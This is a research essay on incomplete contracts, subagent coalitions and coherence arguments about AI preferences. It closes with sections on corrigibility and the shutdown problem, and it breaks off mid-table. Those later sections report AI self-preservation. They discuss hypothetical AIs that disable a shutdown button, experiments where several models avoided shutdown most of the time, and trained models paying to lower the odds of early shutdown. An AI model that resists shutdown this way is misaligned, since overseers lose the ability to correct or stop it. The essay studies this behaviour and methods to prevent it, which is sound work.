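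If the parties can't rule out renegotiation, the number of possible events matters. Ilya Segal (1999) and, separately, Hart and Moore in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) modeled parties who can renegotiate and may need any one of a vast number of goods. If the parties specify one of a thousand goods in advance, they will usually choose the wrong one. They could instead agree to report later which good they need, but the contract would have to punish false reports, and renegotiation weakens the punishments. In these models, as the number of possible goods grows, the advantage of even the best contract over no contract shrinks to zero.

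Fining a false challenger creates a problem because someone must receive the money. If the other party receives it, that party has a reason to make even a true challenge fail. If an outsider receives it, the two parties will agree to share the money between themselves instead. Maskin avoids this with a fine that depends on a coin toss. Suppose Alice has 100, her utility is the square root of her money, and Bob cares only about his average gain. A toss in which she wins 100 from Bob or loses 100 to him is as bad for her as losing 50 for certain, but Bob gains nothing on average. With random fines like this, risk-averse parties can achieve the best result even if they can renegotiate.

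The remedy works only if members value each extra unit of the currency less than the one before. If subagents trade in computing time and each values it in proportion to the amount, a fair toss is not a punishment, because no member expects to lose by it.

Small doubts cause a different problem. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) considers a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer, who is supposed to pay what it is worth. Buyer and seller both know the value, but no court can check it. The buyer states a value and pays that amount, unless he says 10 and the seller challenges him. If challenged, he must pay an outsider a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller gets the 6, and the outsider passes the fine on to the seller. If he refuses, the seller must also pay the outsider 9, and a coin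 toss decides who gets the good.

A challenged buyer who values the good at 14 will buy it, because a gain of 8 is better than a 50% chance of 14, but one who values it at 10 will refuse, because a gain of 4 is worse than a 50% chance of 10. The seller therefore challenges only lies, and a buyer who lies gets 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 instead of the 0 he would get by telling the truth.

Now suppose the buyer and seller each have a tiny chance of misjudging the value, and the buyer's judgement is more reliable. If buyers always told the truth, a seller who thought the good was worth 14 but heard the buyer say 10 would conclude that she was mistaken and would not challenge. A buyer could then safely say 10 every time, so always telling the truth is no longer an equilibrium, however small the chance of error.

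Aghion and colleagues prove a more general result. If a rule violates a condition called Maskin monotonicity, then for any procedure meant to implement it, some arbitrarily small doubts create an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. Under this condition, a rule that picks an outcome in one situation must also pick it in any other situation where the outcome hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking. The pricing rule violates the condition because when the value rises from 10 to 14, a sale at 10 falls in nobody's ranking, but the rule now sets the price at 14.

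*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) responds that these doubts are too general, because each party usually knows its own preferences better than anyone else does. In the example, though, the seller fails to challenge because the buyer knows his own value better than she does. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) tested such a procedure in a laboratory experiment in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, and found that a substantial number of participants' reports were false even when everyone knew the value exactly.

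Maskin and Tirole have shown that the difficulty of describing events cannot by itself explain why contracts are incomplete. Their theorem gives less support to the idea that a coalition will settle everything in advance, because it assumes that people can forecast their payoffs well. Maskin concedes that this may be too much to expect, and subagents would need to do it for choices that none of them has thought of yet.

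### Terms that the parties leave out on purpose

Contracts sometimes leave out events that people could have foreseen. Few contracts in 2020 covered a pandemic, although a pandemic is easy to describe. *More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2024) suggests that people may leave out such terms even when writing them costs nothing, because each term becomes a reference point in later disputes about events the contract doesn't cover.

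Suppose Alice does a regular job for Bob, who sometimes needs an extra task. They consider a contract term that prices extra tasks in busy weeks at 7. In some busy weeks the task would cost her 2 and be worth 4 to him, and in others it would cost her 10 and be worth 12. In a quiet week, he needs a task that will cost her 14 and is worth 20 to him. If their contract doesn't mention extra tasks and both think it is fair to split the gain equally, they settle on a price of 17.

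With the term in place, Alice can point to the cheap busy weeks, when she earned 5 more than her cost. This task creates a gain of 6 instead of 2, so she adds half the increase and feels entitled to 7 above her cost, or 21. Bob points to the expensive busy weeks, when she earned 3 less than her cost, and the same reasoning leads him to 13. Neither can expect a price above 20 or below 14, so their claims become 20 and 14, which are still 6 apart. In Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's model, people who get less than they feel entitled to retaliate by doing their part grudgingly. If each point of grievance reduces the other side's gain by half a point, they lose 3 of the 6 they had to gain. A different price for busy weeks could halve the gap but not close it.

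The term does harm here because "busy weeks" covers very different cases and because the two would otherwise have agreed about what was fair. If they would have disagreed strongly about fairness without the term, it would have prevented a dispute in busy weeks and made the one in quiet weeks only slightly worse. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart therefore expect people who have worked together for a long time to write less complete contracts than people who have just met.

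This argument assumes that members bear grudges and can act on them without breaking the contract. That is plausible for people, but artificial subagents might not behave this way. If they don't, this reason for leaving terms out of the contract no longer applies, but the reasons based on foresight and enforcement still do.

### How control changes the coalition's choices

Petersen's rule for growing awareness specifies what a single agent should do when an unexpected option appears. A coalition also has to settle who decides. Suppose David and John have agreed on equal weights, so today they will choose pepperoni over anchovy. They then learn that tomorrow's shop sells only pineapple and olive pizzas, which their contract doesn't cover. Pineapple is worth 4 to David and 0 to John, and olive is worth 3.5 to David and 4 to John.

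| Who decides about new toppings | Today | Tomorrow | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Pepperoni | Olive | 5.5 | 7 |
| David, with no new deal | Pepperoni | Pineapple | 6 | 3 |
| David, after a new deal | Anchovy | Olive | 6.5 | 5 |

John would pick olive, which is also the best choice under equal weights. If David decides, he picks pineapple, which maximizes a weighted sum only if his share of the weight is above 8/9. Pepperoni requires his share to be below 2/3, so no single set of weights fits both choices. They can do better if David accepts olive tomorrow in return for anchovy today. That deal is efficient, but it fits only weights that give David between 2/3 and 8/9. Giving David the right to decide about new toppings therefore also changes what they eat on an evening their contract had already settled.

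Subagents that can't foresee every choice can still agree on who will make the unforeseen ones. The coalition may then choose efficiently each time, but the weight it gives each member's utility depends on who has control. Someone who knew every member's utility function and had read the whole contract would still need to know who has control to predict what the coalition would do with a new option.

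Control can also change hands as events unfold. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1992 why a founder with little money might agree to this. An investor in control may close a project that the founder loves but can't afford to save. It can therefore be best to give the founder control when the project's personal value to the founder matters most, and to give the investor control when profits matter most. Hart cites a study of venture capital contracts by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg that supports the model. In these contracts, the investor often takes over the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and gives up most control if the firm does very well. Under the contract both signed at the start, such a firm may follow the founder's wishes in good years and the investor's in bad ones.

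*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies the theory to the reward functions used to train AI systems. A reward function is like a contract that specifies what the agent gets for each action in each situation, and designers leave things out of it for many of the same reasons. If designers later want to correct the reward function, a sufficiently strategic AI might have to be "bought out" of the old one, like a party to a contract that others want to renegotiate.

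Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, because law, custom and their own sense of shame add unwritten terms to the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to predict what a community would condemn. They are writing about a designer and an agent, but shared norms could also fill some of the gaps in agreements between subagents, without giving any one subagent the right to decide.

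## Coalitions that keep a shared procedure instead of merging

A contract can give someone the right to decide whatever it leaves out. That is a simple decision procedure, and subagents could agree on more elaborate ones. Richard Ngo thinks many coalitions should agree on a procedure instead of merging. In his view, subagents that can't trust each other or can't foresee every choice should bargain over an incentive-compatible procedure, not a single utility function. He calls the result coalitional agency.

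In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo applied the idea to the goals inside a single mind. Each goal is a subagent that understands its situation and tries to preserve itself. The agent's desire to make its goals more systematic has to bargain with the other goals. Outside pressure affects the goals' bargaining positions but doesn't dominate. A simple goal can keep its influence after cleverer ones appear because it secured its share earlier, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what Ngo does now.

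Ngo admits these assumptions are open to doubt. The first is less plausible for low-level subagents, and training may change an AI system whether or not its goals would have agreed to the change. It is also unclear what would make the agreements binding. A later self may want to break a costly promise that a less capable earlier self made by mistake. Ngo's tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Ngo leaves open whether many agents would reason this way.

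By 2025 Ngo had turned the idea into a comparison of contracts. A full policy can be Pareto optimal, but it doesn't cover problems that nobody foresaw. A single utility function can cover new problems, but the members can't build it without learning each other's utilities, which they may lie about. A procedure covers new problems because the members are still there to operate it. But its behaviour is hard to predict, since the members have goals and beliefs but the procedure may have none.

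Ngo's simplest procedures include giving each subagent control of one type of decision and picking a random subagent to make each decision. They have these results for the earlier pair of decisions, in which equal weights gave each subagent 2.

| Procedure | Subagent 1 expects | Subagent 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 controls the first decision, subagent 2 the second | 2 | 2 |
| Subagent 2 controls the first decision, subagent 1 the second | 1 | 1 |
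| A coin toss decides who controls each decision | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No subagent reports anything under these procedures, so none can gain by lying. The procedures still differ by a factor of two in what they give the subagents. Incentive compatibility is therefore not enough to choose between them, and the subagents have to bargain over which one to use. Ngo suggests standard tools such as the Nash bargaining solution, but knew of little work on applying them to procedures for unforeseen problems.

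### Cake-cutting, markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's best-known example is cut-and-choose, in which Alice cuts a cake in two and Bob takes the piece he prefers. Each can be sure of getting at least half the cake by their own valuation, Alice by cutting it into pieces she values equally and Bob by choosing the better one.

Cut-and-choose guarantees little beyond that minimum. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob likes only chocolate. If Alice cuts without knowing Bob's tastes and puts half of each flavour in each piece, both get half of what the whole cake is worth to them. Giving Bob all the chocolate and Alice all the vanilla would double his utility without reducing hers. If she knows his tastes, she can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets almost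 three quarters of the cake's value to her. So cut-and-choose can miss the frontier, and the cutter can gain by cutting the cake into pieces she values unequally.

For more complex coalitions, Ngo starts from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a prediction that the agent acts to make true. If subagents disagree, the standard approach is to average their predictions, weighted by confidence. Subagents could exploit this by misstating their predictions or confidence. Ngo would replace the averaging with three other methods.

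Beliefs about the world would come from a prediction market, where subagents buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens. This rewards accuracy, lets subagents specialize, and pays them to remove logical inconsistencies. Ngo takes Critch's rule, which moves influence towards better predictors, as evidence that bargaining leads to something like a market. The match is exact if the subagents have logarithmic utility for money. Suppose Alice and Bob do, and they start with equal money but put the chance of rain at 0.8 and 0.2. A claim that pays $1 if it rains then costs 50 cents, and after a rainy day Alice has four times as much money as Bob, the same ratio as under Critch's rule. But if they cared only about their average winnings, they would bet everything, and one rainy day would bankrupt Bob.

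Market prices are also less reliable when they affect what the coalition does. If the coalition cancels a picnic whenever the price of rain goes above 60 cents, a member who hates picnics may overpay for claims on rain.

Ngo doesn't think a prediction market should choose actions, because a subagent can profit by predicting any part of a complicated plan, but carrying out the plan requires coordinating every part. Picking the plan with the highest claimed value would encourage subagents to exaggerate. Ngo's hunch is that they should instead bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earns, following a framework called BRIA. A subagent that bids more than it expects to earn risks a loss, which discourages exaggeration. A commenter objected that a subagent might still overbid to mislead the others and profit later. Subagents might also underbid. If winners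 pay their own bids, a subagent with a plan worth 10 gains nothing by bidding 10, so it bids less and may lose to a worse plan.

The auction also needs someone to decide what a completed plan has earned, and subagents with different values will disagree about that. A market can't settle this because no later event shows whose values were right. Ngo therefore proposes a vote by random ballot, in which each option wins with probability equal to its share of the votes. Toby Ord and a co-author had suggested this method for a person torn between moral theories. Random ballots encourage compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob each have utility equal to the square root of their share of a cake. Each has an expected utility of 0.5 if both vote to have the whole cake for themselves, but gets about 0.71 if both vote for an even split.

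Ngo concedes that bargaining over votes also rewards threats. Alice would normally accept any deal worth at least 0.5 to her, or a quarter of the cake. If Bob threatens to vote for something that would leave her at −0.4, her expectation without a deal falls to 0.3, and she would accept as little as 9% of the cake.

Ngo conjectures that expected-utility maximizers bargaining over procedures under ideal conditions would often arrive at roughly this combination. The coalition would then have beliefs, given by its market prices, and goals, given by its votes. Nobody has proved this, and Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative. *Coalitional agency* lists open problems, including which axiom could replace independence and how to stop a coalition from becoming dysfunctional, as organizations can when too many people have a say in every decision. Possible remedies are to give subagents clearly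 separate areas of responsibility or to reorganize the coalition from time to time, though the subagents would have to trust whoever does the reorganizing.

### Could the members just pick a leader at random?

One critic argued that such a coalition would be unstable because its members could draw lots for a leader, and the coalition would then have one utility function. The critic also expected evolution or training to turn the parts of a successful coalition into components of a single agent. A Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of specialized organisms that people easily mistake for one jellyfish. Ngo answered that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier. He agreed that coalitions can collapse into dictatorships, as countries do, but thought that countries where this happens tend to be overtaken by others.

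Whether Ngo is right about the frontier depends on the members' utilities. If Alice's and Bob's utilities equal their shares of one cake, a fair draw for the whole cake gives each an expected utility of 0.5, the same as an even split. The draw is then on the frontier, and Ngo's answer fails. If their utilities are the square roots of their shares, the draw still gives each an expected utility of 0.5, but a guaranteed quarter of the cake would give each the same and leave half the cake to share, so the draw is below the frontier.

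Choosing a leader at random can be inefficient even when utilities are linear in goods. In the pair of decisions above, if one randomly chosen subagent controls both, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each expects 1.5 before the draw, although both could have had 2. A random leader is efficient only if the members have nothing to gain from sharing or from giving way to whoever cares more.

So Ngo is usually right about a selfish leader. But the members could appoint a leader who maximizes the equally weighted sum of their utilities. That leader would split the cake evenly in the square-root case and give each subagent 2 in the pair of decisions. The coalition would still become a single maximizer, this time on the frontier. Lies, broken promises and unforeseen choices, the problems Ngo started with, prevent this. If the members could solve those problems, they would have little reason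 to keep the procedure.

Ngo also gives a reason not to merge that has less to do with trust. Subagents may understand the world through different concepts, and a merger may lose some of those concepts. One subagent might produce a clever plan that another can't fault on the plan's own terms but, from experience, expects to fail. A shared procedure can let both subagents influence the decision. The critic replied that an agent can use several incompatible models without having them compete to control its actions.

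### When every member gains from pooling

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) formalize part of this idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each member of a coalition as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, which describes both what the member would do alone and what it wants. A member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose the logarithm because neural networks are usually trained to maximize the log-probability of the training data.

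The members can combine their probabilities in two ways. In linear pooling, the group's probability for each outcome is the weighted average of the members' probabilities. In logarithmic pooling, it is their weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the results add up to 1, as in Dietrich's rule for combining beliefs. Logarithmic pooling amounts to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities and making outcomes with higher sums more likely. The group draws an outcome at random according to these probabilities instead of always choosing the best one, so it is not an expected-utility maximizer.

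A member gains if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose Alice and Bob both usually choose tea, but Alice sometimes chooses coffee and Bob sometimes chooses juice. With equal weights, they get these results.

| Distribution | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | – |
| Bob alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | – |
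| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −0.23 |

Logarithmic pooling gives coffee and juice low probabilities because each is very unlikely for one of the two members, which leaves more probability for tea, the drink both like best. Lee and colleagues use members like these to prove that every member can strictly gain when there are at least three outcomes.

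With only two outcomes, two members with different distributions can't both gain, because the pooled probability always lies between theirs. If one member chooses tea with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, the logarithmic pool chooses it with probability 0.79. The second member gains 0.08 and the first loses 0.25. If they favour different drinks, both lose.

Linear pooling can't benefit every member, no matter how many outcomes there are. A mixture of different distributions is more random than its members on average, and Lee and colleagues show that this makes the weighted sum of the members' gains negative. They compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random. Random ballot voting also chooses a dictator at random if the voters make no deals, so Ngo's proposal for values depends on the compromises voters reach beforehand.

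Even with logarithmic pooling, some groups have no set of positive weights that makes every member gain. A member can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of as many different members as we like. So the fact that a neural network's output can be split this way is no evidence that the network contains those members. The paper says that the members need not correspond to identifiable parts of a network.

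These gains would not persuade an expected-utility maximizer to sign a contract. Alice's expected utility is −0.33 alone and −0.20 in the logarithmic pool, but it would be −0.11 if she chose tea every time. The pool helps her only because her choices are random when she acts alone. Any member would do at least as well by choosing its favourite outcome every time, because no group can give it more than that. The contracts that David and John sign, by contrast, give each of them something he couldn't get without the other's consent.

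### When does a group behave like one agent?

An outsider may care less about why members joined a coalition than about whether treating it as one agent predicts what it will do. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this into a test that compares a detailed causal model of the members with a simpler model, in which the group is one agent that responds to its circumstances in whatever way maximizes one utility function. A translation rule turns changes to the members into changes to the simpler model. The group passes if both models predict the same results for every change the rule covers. Since any behaviour fits a utility function that values all outcomes equally, Jørgensen and colleagues count an agent as non-trivial only if its behaviour varies with its circumstances.

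A coalition can fail the test even when its members share a goal. Suppose two members each choose 0 or 1, and both get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck. A single agent choosing for both would pick 1. The pair would pass the test if each member assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt.

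A group can also count as an agent with a goal that none of its members has. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims to maximize reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the two together count as an agent that maximizes reward.

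They then measured how well a country can be modeled as a single agent under each of three voting rules. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country pollutes. Citizens benefit from their country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. The researchers reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting votes. In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' utility functions. They tested it on 500 more and compared its errors with those from predicting that pollution would not change.

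| Voting rule | Error treating countries as agents | Error predicting no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their utility functions, and the country picks the level of pollution with the highest total utility. Payments make honest reporting each citizen's best choice. A sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as the country's, so countries that use VCG fit the simpler model exactly. The missing 5% is the network's error. VCG also weakens Ngo's contrast between weighted sums and honest procedures, because it is an honest procedure that maximizes a weighted sum. However, it requires everyone to value money at a constant rate, and the payments may not sum to zero.

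The random dictator scores poorly because the network can't predict which citizen will be drawn. Once a country has drawn its dictator, it acts exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility function. A coalition that draws one permanent leader would be unpredictable before the draw and a single maximizer afterwards, as the critic of Ngo's proposal said.

The median vote is the most informative case because nothing guarantees that it will fit, but the test is lenient. The network can use the preferences of citizens in all five countries to set one adjustable number for each country, and some choice of five numbers will reproduce any five pollution levels. In principle, any deterministic rule could therefore pass, even one that chose the level its citizens liked least, so the score mostly measures how easily the network learns to turn preferences into those numbers. A stricter test would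 let each country's number depend only on its own citizens, then change opinion abroad and check whether the country reacts as its utility function predicts.

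## What this means for the argument that advanced AI must be coherent

Researchers on AI safety care whether subagents merge because of a prediction that advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximizers. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument for this prediction to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. With the usual warning about danger added, it has three premises:

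1. Capable AI agents will avoid dominated strategies.
2. An agent that avoids dominated strategies acts as an expected-utility maximizer.
3. A powerful expected-utility maximizer is likely to be dangerous, because it will gather resources and resist shutdown.

Internal contracting is meant to support premise 2. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee with vetoes, an apparent counterexample, follows a dominated strategy because its members pass up gains they could all have had.

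### Yudkowsky and Thornley on coherence theorems

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem proves premise 2. The closest candidate is the complete class theorem. Under this theorem, a policy is undominated across all possible circumstances exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to those circumstances. The proof resembles the frontier argument, with circumstances in place of subagents and probabilities in place of weights. But to plot a policy as a point, we need a number for how good each result is, and the preferences of an agent with preferential gaps don't determine one. The theorem therefore assumes completeness, which premise 2 was supposed to establish.

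Yudkowsky replied in the comments that money pumps can close this gap. He would charge an agent with circular preferences a penny for each swap around the circle. If the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete such a circle, and the agent would have no reason to object. Money pumps would then establish transitivity and completeness, and the complete class theorem would establish the rest of the argument.

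Thornley answered that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down, a policy similar to the Caprice rule. Thornley added that the penny trades rule out only circular preferences, whereas an expected-utility maximizer must also have transitive preferences.

A commenter then tried to construct a money pump against an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preference gap between A and C. The agent might pick C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another to swap B for A, ending up two cents poorer than if it had picked A at the start. But if it knows these offers are coming, it can see that picking C would leave it with A minus two cents, so it picks A.

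Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of something that steers the future powerfully, can't be viewed as a maximizer and isn't dominated. He pointed out that nobody can exploit a rock, but only because it has no preferences. Thornley thought the comparison failed because we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. David and John, with their three undominated plans for two evenings of pizza, are a better example than the rock, but they don't steer the future powerfully.

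The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Another commenter suggested that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding precisely how agents work, will probably get something very close to an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley agreed that this could well be right, but disputes the claim that a powerful agent that starts out with gaps in its preferences will later lose them because of money pumps. The argument about contracts between subagents is also meant to show that such an agent will lose its gaps, but because of the contracts rather than money pumps.

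### What coherence costs

Bales doubts premise 1 too. A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the necessary offers. Someone could also take advantage of an AI by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market, and even a perfect maximizer is vulnerable to all three. The work of removing every inconsistency could instead go into making the AI better at finance. Exact maximization over a detailed model of the world is also computationally intractable. Company boards can have circular preferences because they vote by majority, even though they face fierce competition.

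Another drawback Bales describes arises when an AI designs its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that ranks A above C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, although the original AI prefers C. Gaps in preferences create a similar problem, because an AI with no preference between A and B gains nothing from a successor that pays to swap one for the other. Subagents do better, because each gets something in return for giving up its veto.

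Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will push AI towards approximating a maximizer, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This conclusion is much weaker than premises 1 and 2 together. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model what an AI will do. Bales instead finds the continuity axiom unsupported. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster and the same amount to avoid a 0.01% risk, but it never accepts a sure loss.

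Even if premises 1 and 2 were true, we could infer little from them about behaviour. An agent could be maximizing utility even if it pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but it might value a banana most at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Bales shows that we can fit any behaviour this way, so we can't predict anything from the claim that AI will maximize expected utility until we know what kind of utility function it will have.

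### From maximizing to danger

Some critics of premise 3 use this freedom to describe safe maximizers. For example, an AI trader could get a utility of 1 for copying a pure profit-maximizer when the profit-maximizer's choice is legal, and 1 for making no trade when it isn't. The trader's preferences can be complete, but it has no reason to break the law for money. Similarly, chess programs that consider only legal moves play far better than any human without trying to hack the game.

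These critics admit that such an AI may be harder to train. For example, a bank learns its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. It is also unclear whether preferences about actions would survive once AI systems design their successors. The dispute therefore depends on which agents are easy to train, competitive and stable, and decision theory alone can't determine that.

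The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, makes its case partly through corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), considers an AI with an ordinary goal U₁ and a goal U₂ of shutting down cleanly. Its utility function V equals U₁ if nobody ever presses a shutdown button and U₂ if somebody does. If the AI builds other AIs, it will try to make them follow V too, so they will respond to the button.

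The problem is that V makes the AI care whether somebody presses the button. Suppose it expects a value of 10 if nobody does and 4 if somebody does, and thinks the chance of a press is 30%. Its overall expected value is then 8.2. If disabling the button guarantees no press but lowers the value from 10 to 9, the AI will disable it. If it expected 12 from a press, it would want to press the button itself. It is indifferent only when the two values are exactly equal, and even a slight change in either value alone would end that indifference.

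*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) defends MIRI's confidence that alignment is difficult. It accepts that people are right to be wary of such confidence about something that has never happened, but argues that technical understanding can justify it. One commenter replied that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to fit MIRI's description of the agents to worry about, yet the problems MIRI warns about hardly affected its behavior. In the commenter's view, MIRI has mistaken a mathematical ideal for an account of how intelligence works.

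Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the danger depends on further assumptions about what the AI cares about. A request to shut down is evidence that something is about to go badly wrong. In the button example, the AI might therefore lower its estimate of the value of carrying on from 10 to 3, and it would then prefer shutting down, which is worth 4. This is a good reply if the AI cares about the harm that worries people. If it cares only about making paperclips, learning that people are alarmed may not change its estimate of 10.

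Thorstad also thinks experiments have shown less than they seem to. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore account for much of the behaviour, and none of these tests involved a model about to cause serious harm.

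### Reflection, designers and training

An AI could lose its preferential gaps through reflection on its own preferences, removal by its designers, or training. The contract argument supports these three possibilities to different degrees.

The argument gives a single agent that looks ahead little reason to fill the gaps in its preferences on reflection, because the agent can avoid dominated outcomes without doing so. The argument is stronger for a system whose parts have different goals, can foresee a joint gain and can hold each other to a deal. Those parts have a reason to sign a contract if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but they might agree on a shared procedure, as in coalitional agency, instead of a single utility function.

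The argument is strongest when applied to designers, who can fix a short-sighted system's preferences in advance. But depending on its goals, a company may fill gaps in an AI's preferences to get the highest possible score or deliberately create them so that it can switch the AI off.

Training can fill gaps in an agent's preferences without making any part of the system better off. Reinforcement learning usually scores behaviour with a single number. If the agent can always tell what situation it is in, some policy that never randomizes earns the maximum reward, so training can maximize reward without preserving arbitrary choices. This pressure towards complete preferences could be strong, but it doesn't come from contracts between subagents.

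### Using gaps to keep an AI from resisting shutdown

Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences as a safeguard in case an AI learns the wrong goals. A trajectory is everything an AI does and everything that happens to it before it shuts down. Thornley would train the AI to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but a preferential gap between trajectories of different lengths. Most gaps disappear if one option improves enough. For example, many people would give up a wedding album for a thousand Fabergé eggs. Under Thornley's proposal, no improvement to a longer trajectory should make the AI prefer it to a shorter one. In the button example, a tie disappears as soon as the AI's prospects change, but this gap would remain.

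An AI that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would still be unsafe. But Thornley argues that a competent AI in the real world never chooses outright how long it will run before shutdown. It can't rule out being shut down at other times, so it can only change the odds. If it has no preference between two outcomes, it has no reason to give anything up to make one more likely. Thornley calls the resulting condition Neutrality. If two options leave the same run lengths possible, and one is better given some length and at least as good given every other, the AI takes it, whatever the odds of each length.

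For example, suppose an AI is writing a legal brief and can spend some of its time on a script that makes an early shutdown less likely.

| Choice | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | Score 3 (65% chance) | Score 9 (35% chance) | 5.10 |
| Write the script | Score 1 (25% chance) | Score 7 (75% chance) | 5.50 |

An AI that maximizes its expected score writes the script. A neutral AI doesn't, because the script costs it two points whenever shutdown comes.

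This works only as long as the gaps in the AI's preferences remain. If the AI came to rank a late score of 7 above an early score of 3, it would have a reason to write the script. We could describe the AI as a committee in which one member favours long trajectories and another favours short ones, and under Wentworth and Lorell's argument the two should then make a contract. But that description doesn't mean the AI contains subagents able to make one. The risk of losing the gaps is greater if training has produced real subagents that disagree about how long to keep running.

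A neutral AI might, on reflection, have reason to do more than fill gaps in its preferences, because those preferences also violate independence. Suppose X gives it 1 unit in a short run (80% likely) or 6 in a long run (20%), and Y gives it 1 in a short run (20%) or 5 in a long run (80%). It prefers X, which is as good as Y in a short run and better in a long one. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether it gets the gamble it chooses or a long run worth 1 for certain. Its long runs then average about 1.8 if it chooses X and 2.8 if it chooses Y, so it prefers Y. Thornley acknowledges that money pumps for independence might prompt such an AI to change its preferences. The reply is that rewriting itself would take resources, and that a neutral AI would use the method that takes the fewest, which people would probably notice easily.

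### Training language models to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues (2025) first trained very simple agents this way on small grids, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The method, called DReST ("Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories"), gives the AI the same task many times without letting it see which lengths it chose before. Each time, the AI's reward depends on its score as a fraction of the best possible score at the length it chose, and is lower if it has already chosen that length often. The AI therefore earns the most reward by picking a length at random and then scoring as high as it can.

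In October 2026 the team reran its language-model experiments because the order of the options had partly driven the earlier results. The revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training four models on 2,048 prompts. In one prompt, the model can produce an analysis scoring 5 or 3 if it shuts down after 50,000 timesteps, or 9 or 7 if it shuts down after 100,000. For comparison, the team also trained the same models with an ordinary reward proportional to the score. The team then tested all the models on 500 prompts about new kinds of task, with eight answers to each prompt.

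The table's measure of randomness is 0 for a model that always chooses the same length and 1 for one that chooses both equally often. Even a perfectly random model would average about 0.90, because the measure is based on only eight answers. The other columns show how often models paid to influence shutdown in problems like the legal brief, first on the main test and then on problems where paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for DReST.

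| Model | Randomness of length | Paid, main test | Paid, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03, 0.80 | 87%, 68% | 71%, 45% |
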